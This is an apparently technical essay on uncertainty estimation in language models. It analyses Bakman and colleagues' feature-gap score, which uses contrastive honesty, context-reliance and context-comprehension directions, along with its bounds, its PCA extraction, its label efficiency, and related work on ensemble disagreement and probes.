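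The entropy $H(P^*)$ counts as aleatoric because even a perfect model would have it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

In the football example, suppose a correct answer begins with "Spain" 80% of the time and with "The" (as in "The Spanish team") 20% of the time. The model gives "Spain" 40%, "The" 10% and "Argentina" 50%. The aleatoric part is 0.50 nats, because there are two good ways to begin. The epistemic part is 0.69 nats, because the model gives half its probability to a wrong answer.

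The cross-entropy, averaged over a large body of text, is also the loss that training minimises. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits that loss in the same way and treats the KL term as epistemic uncertainty, but it takes the distribution of human text, which contains falsehoods, as the true distribution. A model that matched human text perfectly would have a KL term of zero and would still repeat a popular misconception as often as people write it. Bakman and colleagues need $P^*$ to be a distribution over correct answers, although they also describe its randomness as the randomness of language data.

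The definition applies to one token at a time, given the tokens already written. If the model has just written the wrong answer, "Argentina", a perfect model might continue the sentence in much the same way, so the later tokens could have low epistemic uncertainty despite the error.

### The same model with the best prompt

Nobody knows $P^*$. Bakman and colleagues replace it with the ideal model, which has the same weights but receives the best possible text $s^*$ along with every input $x$:

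$$s^* = \arg\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

Searching for this text is infeasible because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but the theory only requires that it exist. Bakman and colleagues give two reasons to think a prompt can bring the model close to the truth. Adding a prompt can act like fine-tuning, and for any computable function there is a transformer and a prompt that together compute it. The second result is weak support because it doesn't show that a given model with 8 billion parameters is such a transformer.

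Writing $\hat P$ for the ideal model's distribution, the epistemic uncertainty is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,\hat P) + \sum_y P^*(y)\ln\frac{\hat P(y)}{P(y)}$$

The first term is the error that remains even with the best prompt. The approximation leaves it out and weights the second term by $\hat P$ instead of $P^*$, which gives $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)$.

The first term can be large when the model lacks a fact. Suppose someone asks who the world champions are without supplying the passage, and the model gives "Argentina" 88% and "Spain" 12%. If the ideal prompt doesn't mention the 2026 final, the ideal model may give the same probabilities, so the approximate epistemic uncertainty would be zero. But since "Spain" is the only right answer, the true epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln 0.12$, or 2.12 nats.

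The ideal prompt could mention that final, but it can't contain every fact the model lacks, because the same text is used for every question and has to fit in the model's context window. Mistral-7B accepts about 32,000 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a prompt can hold at most 60 kilobytes of information.

The approximation is more plausible in contextual question answering because the passage supplies the missing fact. The model mostly has to use that fact correctly, and an instruction may help it do so. An instruction helps less when a small model lacks the ability to combine two facts from the passage.

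The ideal prompt is the best one on average, so it can be wrong for a particular question. For example, an instruction to trust the passage will probably help with most questions, but not when the passage contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is London". For that question, a model that correctly answers "Warsaw" is far from the ideal model.

In a workshop version of the paper, Bakman and colleagues defined total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the ideal model and the actual one. This definition needs no approximation, but the quantity now measures how far the model falls short of its own best performance. A question that the model can't answer under any prompt may therefore get a low value.

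### Bounding the divergence

The ideal model and the actual model share the output matrix $W$, so any difference between their probabilities must come from their last hidden states, $h^*$ and $h$. Bakman and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P) \;\le\; 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The proof starts from the token scores $z = Wh$ and $z^* = Wh^*$. The log-probability of token $i$ is its score minus a normalising term, $\ln P(i) = z_i - f(z)$, where $f(z) = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Substituting this into the divergence gives

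$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P) = \sum_i \hat P(i)\,(z^*_i - z_i) \;+\; f(z) - f(z^*)$$

The first term is an average of the entries of $z^*-z$, so it can't exceed that vector's length. The second term is the change in $f$ between $z$ and $z^*$. The gradient of $f$ is the softmax, whose length is at most 1, so $f$ can't change by more than the distance between them. Each term is therefore at most $\|z^*-z\|$, which is at most $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$, and adding them gives the factor of 2.

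A model with two tokens shows that this bound can be loose. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the hidden states are also the token scores, and let $h^* = (2, 0)$ and $h = (0, 0)$. The ideal model gives the tokens probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the actual model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.33 nats, but the bound is $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$. The first term of the proof is 1.76 and the second is −1.43, so they mostly cancel, but the proof allows each to be as large as 2.

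Using this cancellation gives a second bound, which isn't in their paper. The whole expression is the error made by approximating $f(z)$ with the tangent to $f$ at $z^*$. By Taylor's theorem, that error is half the variance of the score differences $z^*_i - z_i$, with tokens weighted by the softmax of some point between $z$ and $z^*$. The variance of numbers within a range $r$ is at most $r^2/4$, and $r^2$ is at most $2\|z^*-z\|^2$. Therefore

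$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P) \;\le\; \tfrac14\,\|W\|^2\,\|h^*-h\|^2$$

In the example, this bound gives 1 instead of 4. It is tighter than the linear bound when $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$ is below 8 and looser above 8.

### What a large distance means

Bakman and colleagues drop the factor $2\|W\|$ because it is the same for every answer from a given model and they only need to rank the answers. The quadratic bound would give the same ranking, since both bounds grow with $\|h^*-h\|$. But ranking answers by an upper bound may not rank them by uncertainty. A small distance guarantees a small divergence, but the divergence can also be small when the distance is large.

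If $h^* = (10, 10)$ and $h = (0, 0)$ in the same two-token model, the distance is 14.1 and the linear bound is 28.3, but the divergence is zero because both hidden states give each token a 50% probability. Measured by distance, this answer would look about seven times as uncertain as the one with a divergence of 0.33.

Real models also have hidden-state directions that hardly affect the output. If a better prompt moved the hidden state mainly along those directions, the distance could be large even though the answer barely changed.

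The variance formula suggests a better way to weight the gap between hidden states. For small gaps, the divergence is about half the variance of $W(h^*-h)$ across tokens, with each token weighted by the probability the model assigns it. A shift in the hidden state therefore counts only to the extent that it changes the relative scores of tokens the model might produce.

### Writing the distance as feature gaps

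Since nobody has the ideal prompt, nobody can compute $h^*$ either. Bakman and colleagues therefore break the distance into parts that researchers can interpret. The last hidden state is the sum of what the layers add to it. (The sum also includes the current token's embedding, but that is the same for both models and cancels.) At each layer, one can choose a set of vectors $v_i$ that together span the whole space and write the layer's contribution as a combination of them. Collecting the vectors from all layers gives

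$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad h^* = \sum_i \beta_i v_i, \qquad \|h^*-h\| = \Big\|\sum_i (\beta_i-\alpha_i)\,v_i\Big\|$$

The difference $\beta_i - \alpha_i$ is the *feature gap* along $v_i$. This step is ordinary algebra and would work with any spanning vectors, including random ones. The linear representation hypothesis is needed only to interpret the gaps. If some $v_i$ corresponds to relying on the passage, its gap measures how much more the ideal model relies on the passage than the actual model does. Both models have the same weights, so Bakman and colleagues assume that each vector means the same thing in both.

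The vectors far outnumber the dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so the sum has at least 131,072 terms. Bakman and colleagues describe the features as linearly independent in their introduction, but a 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 linearly independent vectors. One layer's gap can therefore cancel another's, and the same hidden state can be written with many different sets of coefficients.

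The sum is still too long to compute, so the method uses only three features: context reliance, context comprehension and honesty. It omits features such as grammar, where the gap should be negligible because modern models already handle grammar well. The derivation up to this point applies to any language task, and only the choice of features is specific to contextual question answering. The coefficients $\beta_i$ of the ideal model are unknown, so the method has to estimate them from labelled answers.

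Keeping only some of the terms also means that a small sum no longer guarantees low uncertainty. Take two features with directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. If both gaps are 1, the full distance is 1.90. If the gaps are 1 and −1, it is 0.63. Keeping only the first feature gives 1 in both cases, so the shortened sum can be smaller or larger than the true distance. The three-feature score is a hypothesis based on the bound and has to be tested experimentally.

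### Final normalisation

The derivation also leaves out the normalisation that the model applies to the hidden state before the output matrix. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, this divides the state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a fixed factor, which one can treat as part of $W$. Liang and colleagues include the normalisation when they first write out the output step and omit it later for simplicity. Omitting it is harmless for many purposes, but it matters in a proof about distances.

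If $h$ is the state before normalisation, it is a sum of layer contributions, but the bound can fail. For example, if $W$ is the identity, $h^* = (0, 0.1)$ and $h = (0.1, 0)$, the distance is 0.14 and the linear bound would be 0.28. But normalisation turns $h^*$ and $h$ into $(0, 1.41)$ and $(1.41, 0)$, and the divergence between the resulting probabilities is 0.86. States that are far apart can also give the same probabilities. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ become identical after normalisation.

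If $h$ is instead the state after normalisation, the bound holds but the plain sum doesn't. With $r$ and $r^*$ as the root mean squares of the two unnormalised states, the difference becomes

$$\sum_i \Big(\frac{\beta_i}{r^*} - \frac{\alpha_i}{r}\Big)\,v_i$$

The argument therefore holds in a modified form, with each activation measured relative to the norm of its hidden state. A feature that is equally active in both models can then have a gap because other features gave one of the states a larger norm.

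### The cross-entropy in the other order

Bakman and colleagues took the idea of using cross-entropy from Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, but swapped the two distributions. The original measure, proposed for classifiers, is

$$-\sum_y P(y)\ln P^*(y) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

Here the aleatoric part is the entropy of the model's own prediction. The same group used this split earlier in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023).

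Bakman and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty shouldn't depend on how well a model was trained. A model trained with far too high a learning rate may choose tokens almost at random. Its entropy is then very high, and the original measure counts this as uncertainty in the data, although it comes entirely from the training.

Schweighofer and colleagues considered both orders and prefer their own because nobody can make predictions with the true model. Someone who uses a particular model wants to know how random its predictions are and how much uncertainty its mismatch with the truth adds. They use "aleatoric" to mean the randomness of the chosen model's predictions, so a badly trained model has a lot of it. The disagreement is partly about what the word should mean, but Bakman and colleagues' usage is closer to the everyday idea of an ambiguous question.

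The order also affects which mistakes count as serious. Suppose a question has two valid wordings of the same answer, each with a true probability of 50%, and the model uses one of them 99% of the time. In another case, the truth gives one answer 99.9% and its rival 0.1%, but the model gives each 50%. The epistemic parts in nats are:

| Case | $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)$, Bakman and colleagues | $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$, Schweighofer and colleagues |
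|---|---|---|
| Model nearly always uses one of two valid wordings | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Model gives half its probability to a wrong answer | 0.69 | 2.76 |

Bakman and colleagues' order penalises a model for leaving out something the truth includes, so it assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the harmless habit than to the risk of error. Reversing the order penalises the model for including something the truth excludes, which is closer to what an error detector should find. Bakman and colleagues' account of aleatoric uncertainty is more natural, but their epistemic term is not the better measure of risk in these cases.

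The order of the two distributions in the divergence does not affect the feature-gap score. The proof of the bound also holds with the distributions exchanged, so $2\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$ bounds both divergences.

### Disagreement among models

Schweighofer and colleagues show that many known measures follow from two choices: which model makes the prediction, and what replaces the unknown truth. Using one reference model in place of the truth is the simplest option and, in their view, probably a biased one. The ideal model belongs to this group. The textbook Bayesian measure instead uses the average prediction $\bar P$ of many plausible models $P_\theta$, and its epistemic part is their average divergence from it:

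$$I[y;\theta \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,\bar P)\big]$$

The average prediction can be a poor substitute for the true model's prediction. If one plausible model gives "yes" 90% and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, which neither model predicts. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) therefore proposes comparing every model with every other one, since any of them might be the true one. In this example, the textbook measure is 0.37 nats and the pairwise measure, which is never smaller, is 0.88 nats.

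Schweighofer and colleagues tested such measures on image classifiers, using ten separately trained networks to represent the plausible models. They had one network make the predictions and rejected those it was most uncertain about. The area under the accuracy curve was 88.2% when they measured uncertainty by that network's average divergence from the ensemble members, and 87.5% when they used its own entropy. Measuring disagreement therefore improved the result only slightly in these small image models.

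Disagreement can also disappear while the models still lack the relevant information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with a hidden fact that has two equally likely values. The fact has no effect in the situations that supply the training examples, but the answer to the test question depends on it. More examples from those situations never reveal the fact, but observations from situations where it has an effect do. Similarly, if a language model is trained on text from before the 2026 final, more text from that period won't show who won, but a single match report will.

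The textbook measure counts all the uncertainty about the hidden fact as epistemic, although no amount of the usual training data reduces it. This conflicts with the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from the kind that only a different source of data can remove. A passage in the prompt can be such a source.

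Training a good ensemble makes the problem worse. The best prediction without access to the hidden fact is 50%, so every well-trained network converges on 50% and their predictions stop differing. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The cross-entropy definition gives the right value here, because the divergence of the 50% prediction from the true 90% or 10% is also 0.368 nats. But computing it requires the true distribution, and substituting an ideal model that also lacks access to the hidden fact would again give an uncertainty of zero.

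Networks can also disagree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Young shows that when a linear model has more parameters than training examples, the disagreement depends on the spread of the random starting weights. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the training data stay the same.

### The part an ensemble can't detect

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a language model's epistemic uncertainty disagreement can reveal. They combine the predictions of several models and split the average member's loss above the irreducible minimum $E$:

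$$\text{average loss} - E = \underbrace{(\text{average loss} - \text{combined loss})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(\text{combined loss} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part is zero if all the models agree. The invisible part contains the errors they share, for example because all of them are too small to represent the right prediction. The textbook decomposition wrongly counts these errors as aleatoric uncertainty. If every model predicts 50% because none of them can predict any better, their disagreement is zero, so the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty.

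Both parts shrink as models grow, but at different rates. For the DataDecide models trained on the web corpus C4, the fitted curves imply that a model with ten times as many parameters has about 31% less visible uncertainty and 42% less invisible uncertainty. The other model families show the same pattern, so disagreement reveals a larger share of this uncertainty in larger models. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on $E$, which nobody can measure directly. $E$ is estimated at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334.

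Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement between ensemble members collapses as models become more complex, and suggested that a large network may itself act as an ensemble. Because disagreement reflects only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, a fall in disagreement alone doesn't show how much epistemic uncertainty is left.

Ensembles of language models take a lot of compute, and versions that take less lose much of the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained ensembles of small models that read text byte by byte, with the members of each ensemble sharing the first part of their training. Their fitted curve predicts that members that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement between independently trained models. Sharing one set of weights and training only small additions to it, a method known as LoRA, reduced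 disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The ideal model shares all of its weights with the actual model, so the two will probably share many errors.

A larger model can also stand in for the truth, and it may store facts that no prompt could draw out of the smaller one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B in this role for smaller Qwen models and measured how far each prediction diverged from the larger model's. At larger sizes, disagreement predicted this divergence better than entropy or a linear probe on hidden states did. Someone who can run the larger model for every question could use its answers instead.

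*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares text generated by different language models. When one model gave the same answer in every sample, other models disagreed with it more often if the answer was wrong. Comparing models can therefore expose some of the confident errors that sampling a single model misses, but not errors that all the models share, such as naming the same outdated world champion.

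## Extracting the three features and combining them

To turn the feature-gap theory into a score, researchers need a direction for each of the three features and an estimate of how far the model falls short along it. Bakman and colleagues obtain both from up to 256 questions, each with a passage, a reference answer and a correctness label for the model's own answer. Their procedure has seven steps:

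1. Give the model each question and passage with the standard prompt, which tells it to answer from the passage, and record its greedy answer.
2. For each feature, run the model on that same answer under two contrasting prompts, and save the hidden states at every layer.
3. Subtract the hidden states under the second prompt from those under the first.
4. At each layer, take the strongest principal component of these differences over all the labelled examples. This is the feature's direction at that layer.
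5. For each feature, keep the layer whose activations give the highest PRR on the labelled answers.
6. Fit three weights, one per feature, so that the weighted activations predict the correctness labels.
7. For a new answer, compute one dot product per feature and combine the three results using the weights.

In step 2 the model reads the same existing answer under each prompt, so any difference has to come from the prompts. If it wrote a new answer each time, an instruction to be honest might produce "Spain" and an instruction to lie might produce "Brazil", and the direction would then partly separate Spain from Brazil.

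Step 7 needs no sampling and no extra run of the model.

### The contrasting prompts

| Feature | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | Use only the passage, not your own knowledge | Ignore the passage and use your own knowledge |
| Context comprehension | Standard prompt, with the correct answer appended to the passage | Standard prompt |
| Honesty | Be honest and don't lie | Be a liar and give false information |

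For comprehension, appending the answer simulates a model that has already found the needed information. In the football example, "Spain" would follow the sentence about the final. Only this contrast requires reference answers. The other two directions come from instructions alone, so a developer could extract them from unlabelled questions and save the correctness labels for steps 5 and 6.

The extraction takes about five extra runs per example: two for reliance, two for honesty and one with the appended answer. With 256 examples that makes 1,280 runs, which a developer has to do once per model.

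### Finding the strongest direction

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced this combination of contrasting prompts and principal component analysis (PCA), and found that 5 to 128 pairs were typically enough. PCA looks for the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. With $m_i$ as the difference vector for example $i$ and $\bar m$ as their average, it returns

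$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (m_i - \bar m)\big)^2$$

Subtracting the average is standard in PCA, but here it can remove the shared effect of the prompts, which is what the researchers want to find. Suppose four examples give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1). Changing the prompt adds 3 to the first entry every time, while the second entry varies for other reasons. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves only the variation in the second entry, so PCA returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the shared effect.

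Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. The vectors become (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), which average to zero, and PCA returns (1, 0). *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reverses signs at random instead. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing models' behaviour through their hidden states, offers a version that measures both states in a pair from their midpoint, which also makes the average zero. Bakman and colleagues' formula applies PCA to the plain differences and doesn't specify whether it subtracts the average, but readers can check their public code.

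Long differences also have a large influence, because PCA squares their lengths. An example whose hidden state moves twice as far counts four times as much. Zou and colleagues scale all differences to the same length before applying PCA, but the feature-gap formula doesn't include this step.

PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *EasySteer* chooses the sign that gives the states under the positive prompt the higher average. Without such a rule, step 5, which picks the highest PRR, could skip the best layer because a direction with the wrong sign might have a strongly negative PRR.

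The plain average of the differences avoids these problems. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that this average is the fixed vector that, when added to the hidden states under the negative prompt, brings them closest to their positive counterparts in average squared distance. They also steered Llama-7B-Chat with both kinds of direction on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the average did better than the top principal component on all seven. For refusal, the desired answer had an average probability of 88% with the average difference and 64% with PCA.

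This result doesn't show that PCA is the wrong choice for an uncertainty score, because a direction that changes behaviour well may not be good at detecting errors. But Bakman and colleagues don't report how well their method works with the average difference between prompts in place of PCA, which would be easy to test.

### Choosing a layer

For each layer, Bakman and colleagues average the hidden state over all tokens of the answer and take the dot product of the average with that layer's direction. They then check how well the results separate right answers from wrong ones. They use the same labelled examples to find the directions, choose the layers and fit the weights.

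Choosing the best of many layers makes a feature look better than it is. Suppose a direction carries no information about errors, and half of the labelled answers are wrong. With 256 answers, the standard deviation of its AUROC is 0.036, or 7 points of replacement PRR on a 100-point scale. The best of 32 independent layers would have a PRR of about 15 by chance. With 64 answers, it would be about 30. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows in the same way with fewer labels.

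The chosen layer can perform poorly at test time. On questions about stories, the context-reliance direction chosen for Llama-3.1-8B had a PRR of −16.9, worse than a random order. Choosing the layers on a second labelled set, as Braun and colleagues did for the settings of their probes, would reduce this risk but require more labels.

### Computing the final score

Let $\alpha_i$ be the activation for feature $i$, meaning the dot product of its direction with the averaged hidden state at its chosen layer. The theory also needs the ideal model's activation $\beta_i$. Bakman and colleagues assume that it is a fixed multiple of the actual one, $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$, so the gap becomes $(w_i - 1)\alpha_i$. Adding the three gaps gives a single number:

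$$U = (w_1 - 1)\,\alpha_1 + (w_2 - 1)\,\alpha_2 + (w_3 - 1)\,\alpha_3$$

The weights are chosen to minimise the cross-entropy against the correctness labels. If $U$ is meant to be high for wrong answers, this amounts to the logistic regression used for correctness probes, with $U$ in place of $w \cdot h + b$.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.7 for honesty, 0.4 for context reliance and 0.5 for context comprehension. A user supplies the passage about the 2026 final and asks who the world champions are. The table compares two answers the model might give:

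| | Honesty | Context reliance | Context comprehension | Score $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, $w_i - 1$ | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | |
| Activation for "Spain" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Activation for "Argentina" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.1 |

Each activation is a dot product. The 1.5, for example, could come from an averaged hidden state of (0.5, 1.5) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8). The score for "Spain" is −0.3 × 2.0 − 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −2.0, which corresponds to a 12% probability of being wrong. "Argentina" scores −1.1, which corresponds to 25%. The honesty activation is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the lower reliance and comprehension activations for "Argentina".

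### Comparison with other directions

Fitting weights and choosing layers could produce a useful score from almost any directions. Bakman and colleagues therefore replaced their directions with several alternatives and tested them on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Qasper has questions about scientific papers, HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and NarrativeQA has questions about long stories. The PRR values are on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the last two columns are averages over the three datasets:

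| Directions | Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | Mistral-v0.3-7B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random directions | 34.5 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| PCA, standard prompt only | 4.0 | 26.1 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| PCA, positive prompts only | 45.4 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 42.1 | 18.6 |
| PCA, negative prompts only | 40.5 | 61.3 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 23.3 |
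| Mean of right answers against mean of wrong ones | 48.5 | 53.1 | 36.6 | 49.7 | 51.4 |
| Three contrastive features | 64.9 | 66.6 | 59.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 |

Random directions reached a PRR of 34.5 on one dataset. The hidden states for right and wrong answers differ in many entries, so even a random direction usually picks up part of the difference. A PRR of 30 on its own would be weak evidence that a direction represents honesty or any other specific concept.

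The subtraction in step 3 mattered most on Qwen, where the contrastive features averaged 57.4, compared with 18.6 for directions from only the positive prompts and 23.3 for directions from only the negative prompts. This is probably because hidden states under a single prompt vary mostly with the subject of the question, and subtracting the state for the same question and answer under the other prompt cancels much of that variation. On Llama and Mistral, the negative prompts alone came much closer to the full method.

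The strongest alternative was the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, which needs no contrasting prompts. The three features beat it in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 18 points for Llama but only 1 for Mistral and 6 for Qwen. The comparison also favours the three features, because they can draw on three layers and three fitted weights, while the difference of averages is a single direction. A fairer comparison would combine differences of averages from several layers.

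The exception was Mistral on NarrativeQA, where the features had a PRR of 38.5 and the difference of averages had 48.5. Bakman and colleagues attribute the low result to the length of the stories, 13.3% of which exceed the model's limit of about 32,000 tokens, and suspect that the feature activations become unreliable on such inputs. But the difference of averages used the same model's hidden states on the same stories, so those states still contained useful information about errors. Long inputs may have made the contrastive directions in particular less reliable.

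These tests lack a useful control: three directions extracted in the same way from contrasts that have little to do with correctness, such as formal versus casual instructions. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction extracted from any pair of prompts may capture more of that variation than a random one. If the irrelevant contrasts did nearly as well, the choice of the three features would matter less than the procedure.

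### Performance with fewer labels

Bakman and colleagues repeated the extraction with 64 and 128 labelled examples instead of 256:

| Model and dataset | PRR with 64 labels | PRR with 128 labels | PRR with 256 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 64.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 57.0 | 62.0 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | 57.5 | 63.2 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B, Qasper | 38.3 | 52.2 | 59.5 |
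| Mistral-v0.3-7B, HotpotQA | 49.5 | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B, NarrativeQA | 39.4 | 38.7 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qasper | 41.1 | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NarrativeQA | 37.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

The average PRR over all nine combinations was 49.4 with 64 labels, 55.5 with 128 and 57.3 with 256, so most of the gain came from the first doubling. However, Llama's result on NarrativeQA fell by 3.5 points between 128 and 256 labels, so differences of a few points in this table may be noise.

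Bakman and colleagues claim that the method with 64 labels remains substantially stronger than the alternatives, but their own figures don't support this. In five of the nine combinations of model and dataset (NarrativeQA with all three models, and Qasper with Mistral and Qwen), it did worse than the best score that needs no labels. Nobody knows in advance which unlabelled score will be best, but in the same five cases the method also did worse than perplexity, which requires no extra computation. The largest deficit was on Qasper with Mistral, where perplexity had a PRR of 51.2 and the method had 38.3.

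With 128 labels, the method fell below the best unlabelled score in only two cases, both with Mistral. On HotpotQA, it beat that score for all three models, even with 64 labels. So a developer with only 64 labels can't assume that the features will beat perplexity, and would have to use some of them to find out.

### Does the score measure a gap?

The method never observes the ideal model's hidden state, and the assumption that replaces it, $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$, has odd consequences.

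In the worked example, the weight for context reliance is 0.4. The actual activation for "Spain" is 1.5, so the assumed ideal is 0.6. The ideal model would then rely on the passage less than the actual model does, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The same problem arises whenever activations are positive and more reliance goes with fewer errors, because a score that is high for wrong answers then needs a negative multiplier, and hence a weight below 1.

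The reliance gap is also larger in absolute value for the right answer (0.9) than for the wrong one (0.3). If the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the combined distance is 1.19 for "Spain" and 0.70 for "Argentina". The distance in the theory would therefore rank the right answer as more uncertain. The score ranks them correctly only because it adds signed numbers, whereas the bound uses the length of the combined vector.

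A more sensible assumption gives exactly the same ranking. Suppose the ideal model has a constant level $c_i$ of each feature, and the score adds up the shortfalls with positive weights $k_i$:

$$U' = \sum_i k_i\,(c_i - \alpha_i) = \sum_i k_i c_i - \sum_i k_i\alpha_i$$

The first sum is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect their order. With $k_i = 1 - w_i$, the rest is the original score. The values $c_i$ can be anything, because the labels don't constrain them. The fitted weights therefore describe how the three activations relate to errors and contain no information about an ideal model. The procedure fits a linear classifier with three inputs, in the same family as the correctness probes that read the whole hidden state.

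The activations also differ from the coefficients in the theory. A dot product equals a coefficient only if the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. For example, the vector $h = (1, 0)$ has a coefficient of 1 on $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and 0 on $v_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, but its dot product with $v_2$ is 0.8. The theory also concerns a single token at the last layer, while the score uses averages over the whole answer at up to three layers chosen using PRR.

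Researchers could measure something closer to a gap with data the method already produces. The two comprehension prompts are the standard prompt and the same prompt with the correct answer appended. Projecting the difference between their hidden states onto the comprehension direction, $v \cdot m_i$, shows how far the hidden state on example $i$ is from the state it would have with better information. If the theory is right, these gaps should be larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Plotting them against $\alpha_i$ would also test whether the ideal activation is proportional to the actual one. For context reliance, researchers could even measure the gap on new questions by running the model a second time with the instruction to use only the passage.

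Bakman and colleagues report neither check, so their results support using the three directions as inputs to an error detector but don't test the theory of epistemic uncertainty that led to them. The theory was still useful for suggesting which contrasts to try. With only three inputs, the classifier is also much less likely to overfit than a probe with thousands of weights.

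## Probes of context reliance and context comprehension

Two of the three features in the feature-gap score concern the supplied passage. A probe of context reliance estimates whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, and a probe of context comprehension estimates whether the model found the information it needed. Knowing an answer's source helps find errors only if one source is right more often than the other.

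### When reliance predicts correctness

Suppose the passage about the 2026 final may be right ("Spain defeated Argentina") or wrong ("Brazil defeated Argentina"), and the model may use it or ignore it. A model trained before the final remembers Argentina as champions, and a model trained afterwards remembers Spain:

| Passage | Model uses the passage | Older model ignores it | Newer model ignores it |
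|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Spain (right) | Argentina (wrong) | Spain (right) |
| Wrong | Brazil (wrong) | Argentina (wrong) | Spain (right) |

Using the passage prevents an error only for the older model with the right passage. For the newer model with the wrong passage, it causes one. In the other two combinations the source makes no difference. If the model uses the passage with probability $r$, then

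$$P(\text{right}) = r\,c + (1-r)\,m = m + r\,(c-m)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the passage is right, $m$ is 1 if the memory is right, and both are otherwise 0. Higher reliance therefore means fewer errors only when $c = 1$ and $m = 0$.

Real datasets mix these cases. Suppose a model uses the passage on a random half of the questions, and a perfect reliance probe gives an uncertainty score of 0 when it does and 1 when it doesn't. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is:

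| Passages that are right | Memories that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.40 |

The probe detects reliance without error in all three rows, but in the last row it ranks answers worse than chance. That row is plausible, because the models that Luo and colleagues tested often adopted false answers from passages.

The grading rule can hide the problem. Bakman and colleagues told their judge model to mark an answer correct if it is accurate based on the passage and incorrect if the passage contradicts it. Under that rule, "Brazil" would probably count as correct when the passage names Brazil, so $c$ is effectively always 1.

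### A direction that switches between passage and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that determines whether it answers from memory or from the prompt. They reasoned that the model must retrieve both answers and choose between them. Their prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and an instruction to use it or ignore it. They fine-tuned the instruct version of the model on 2,048 such examples and measured *pair accuracy*, the share of questions on which it gives the statement's answer when told to use the statement and the memorised answer when told to ignore it.

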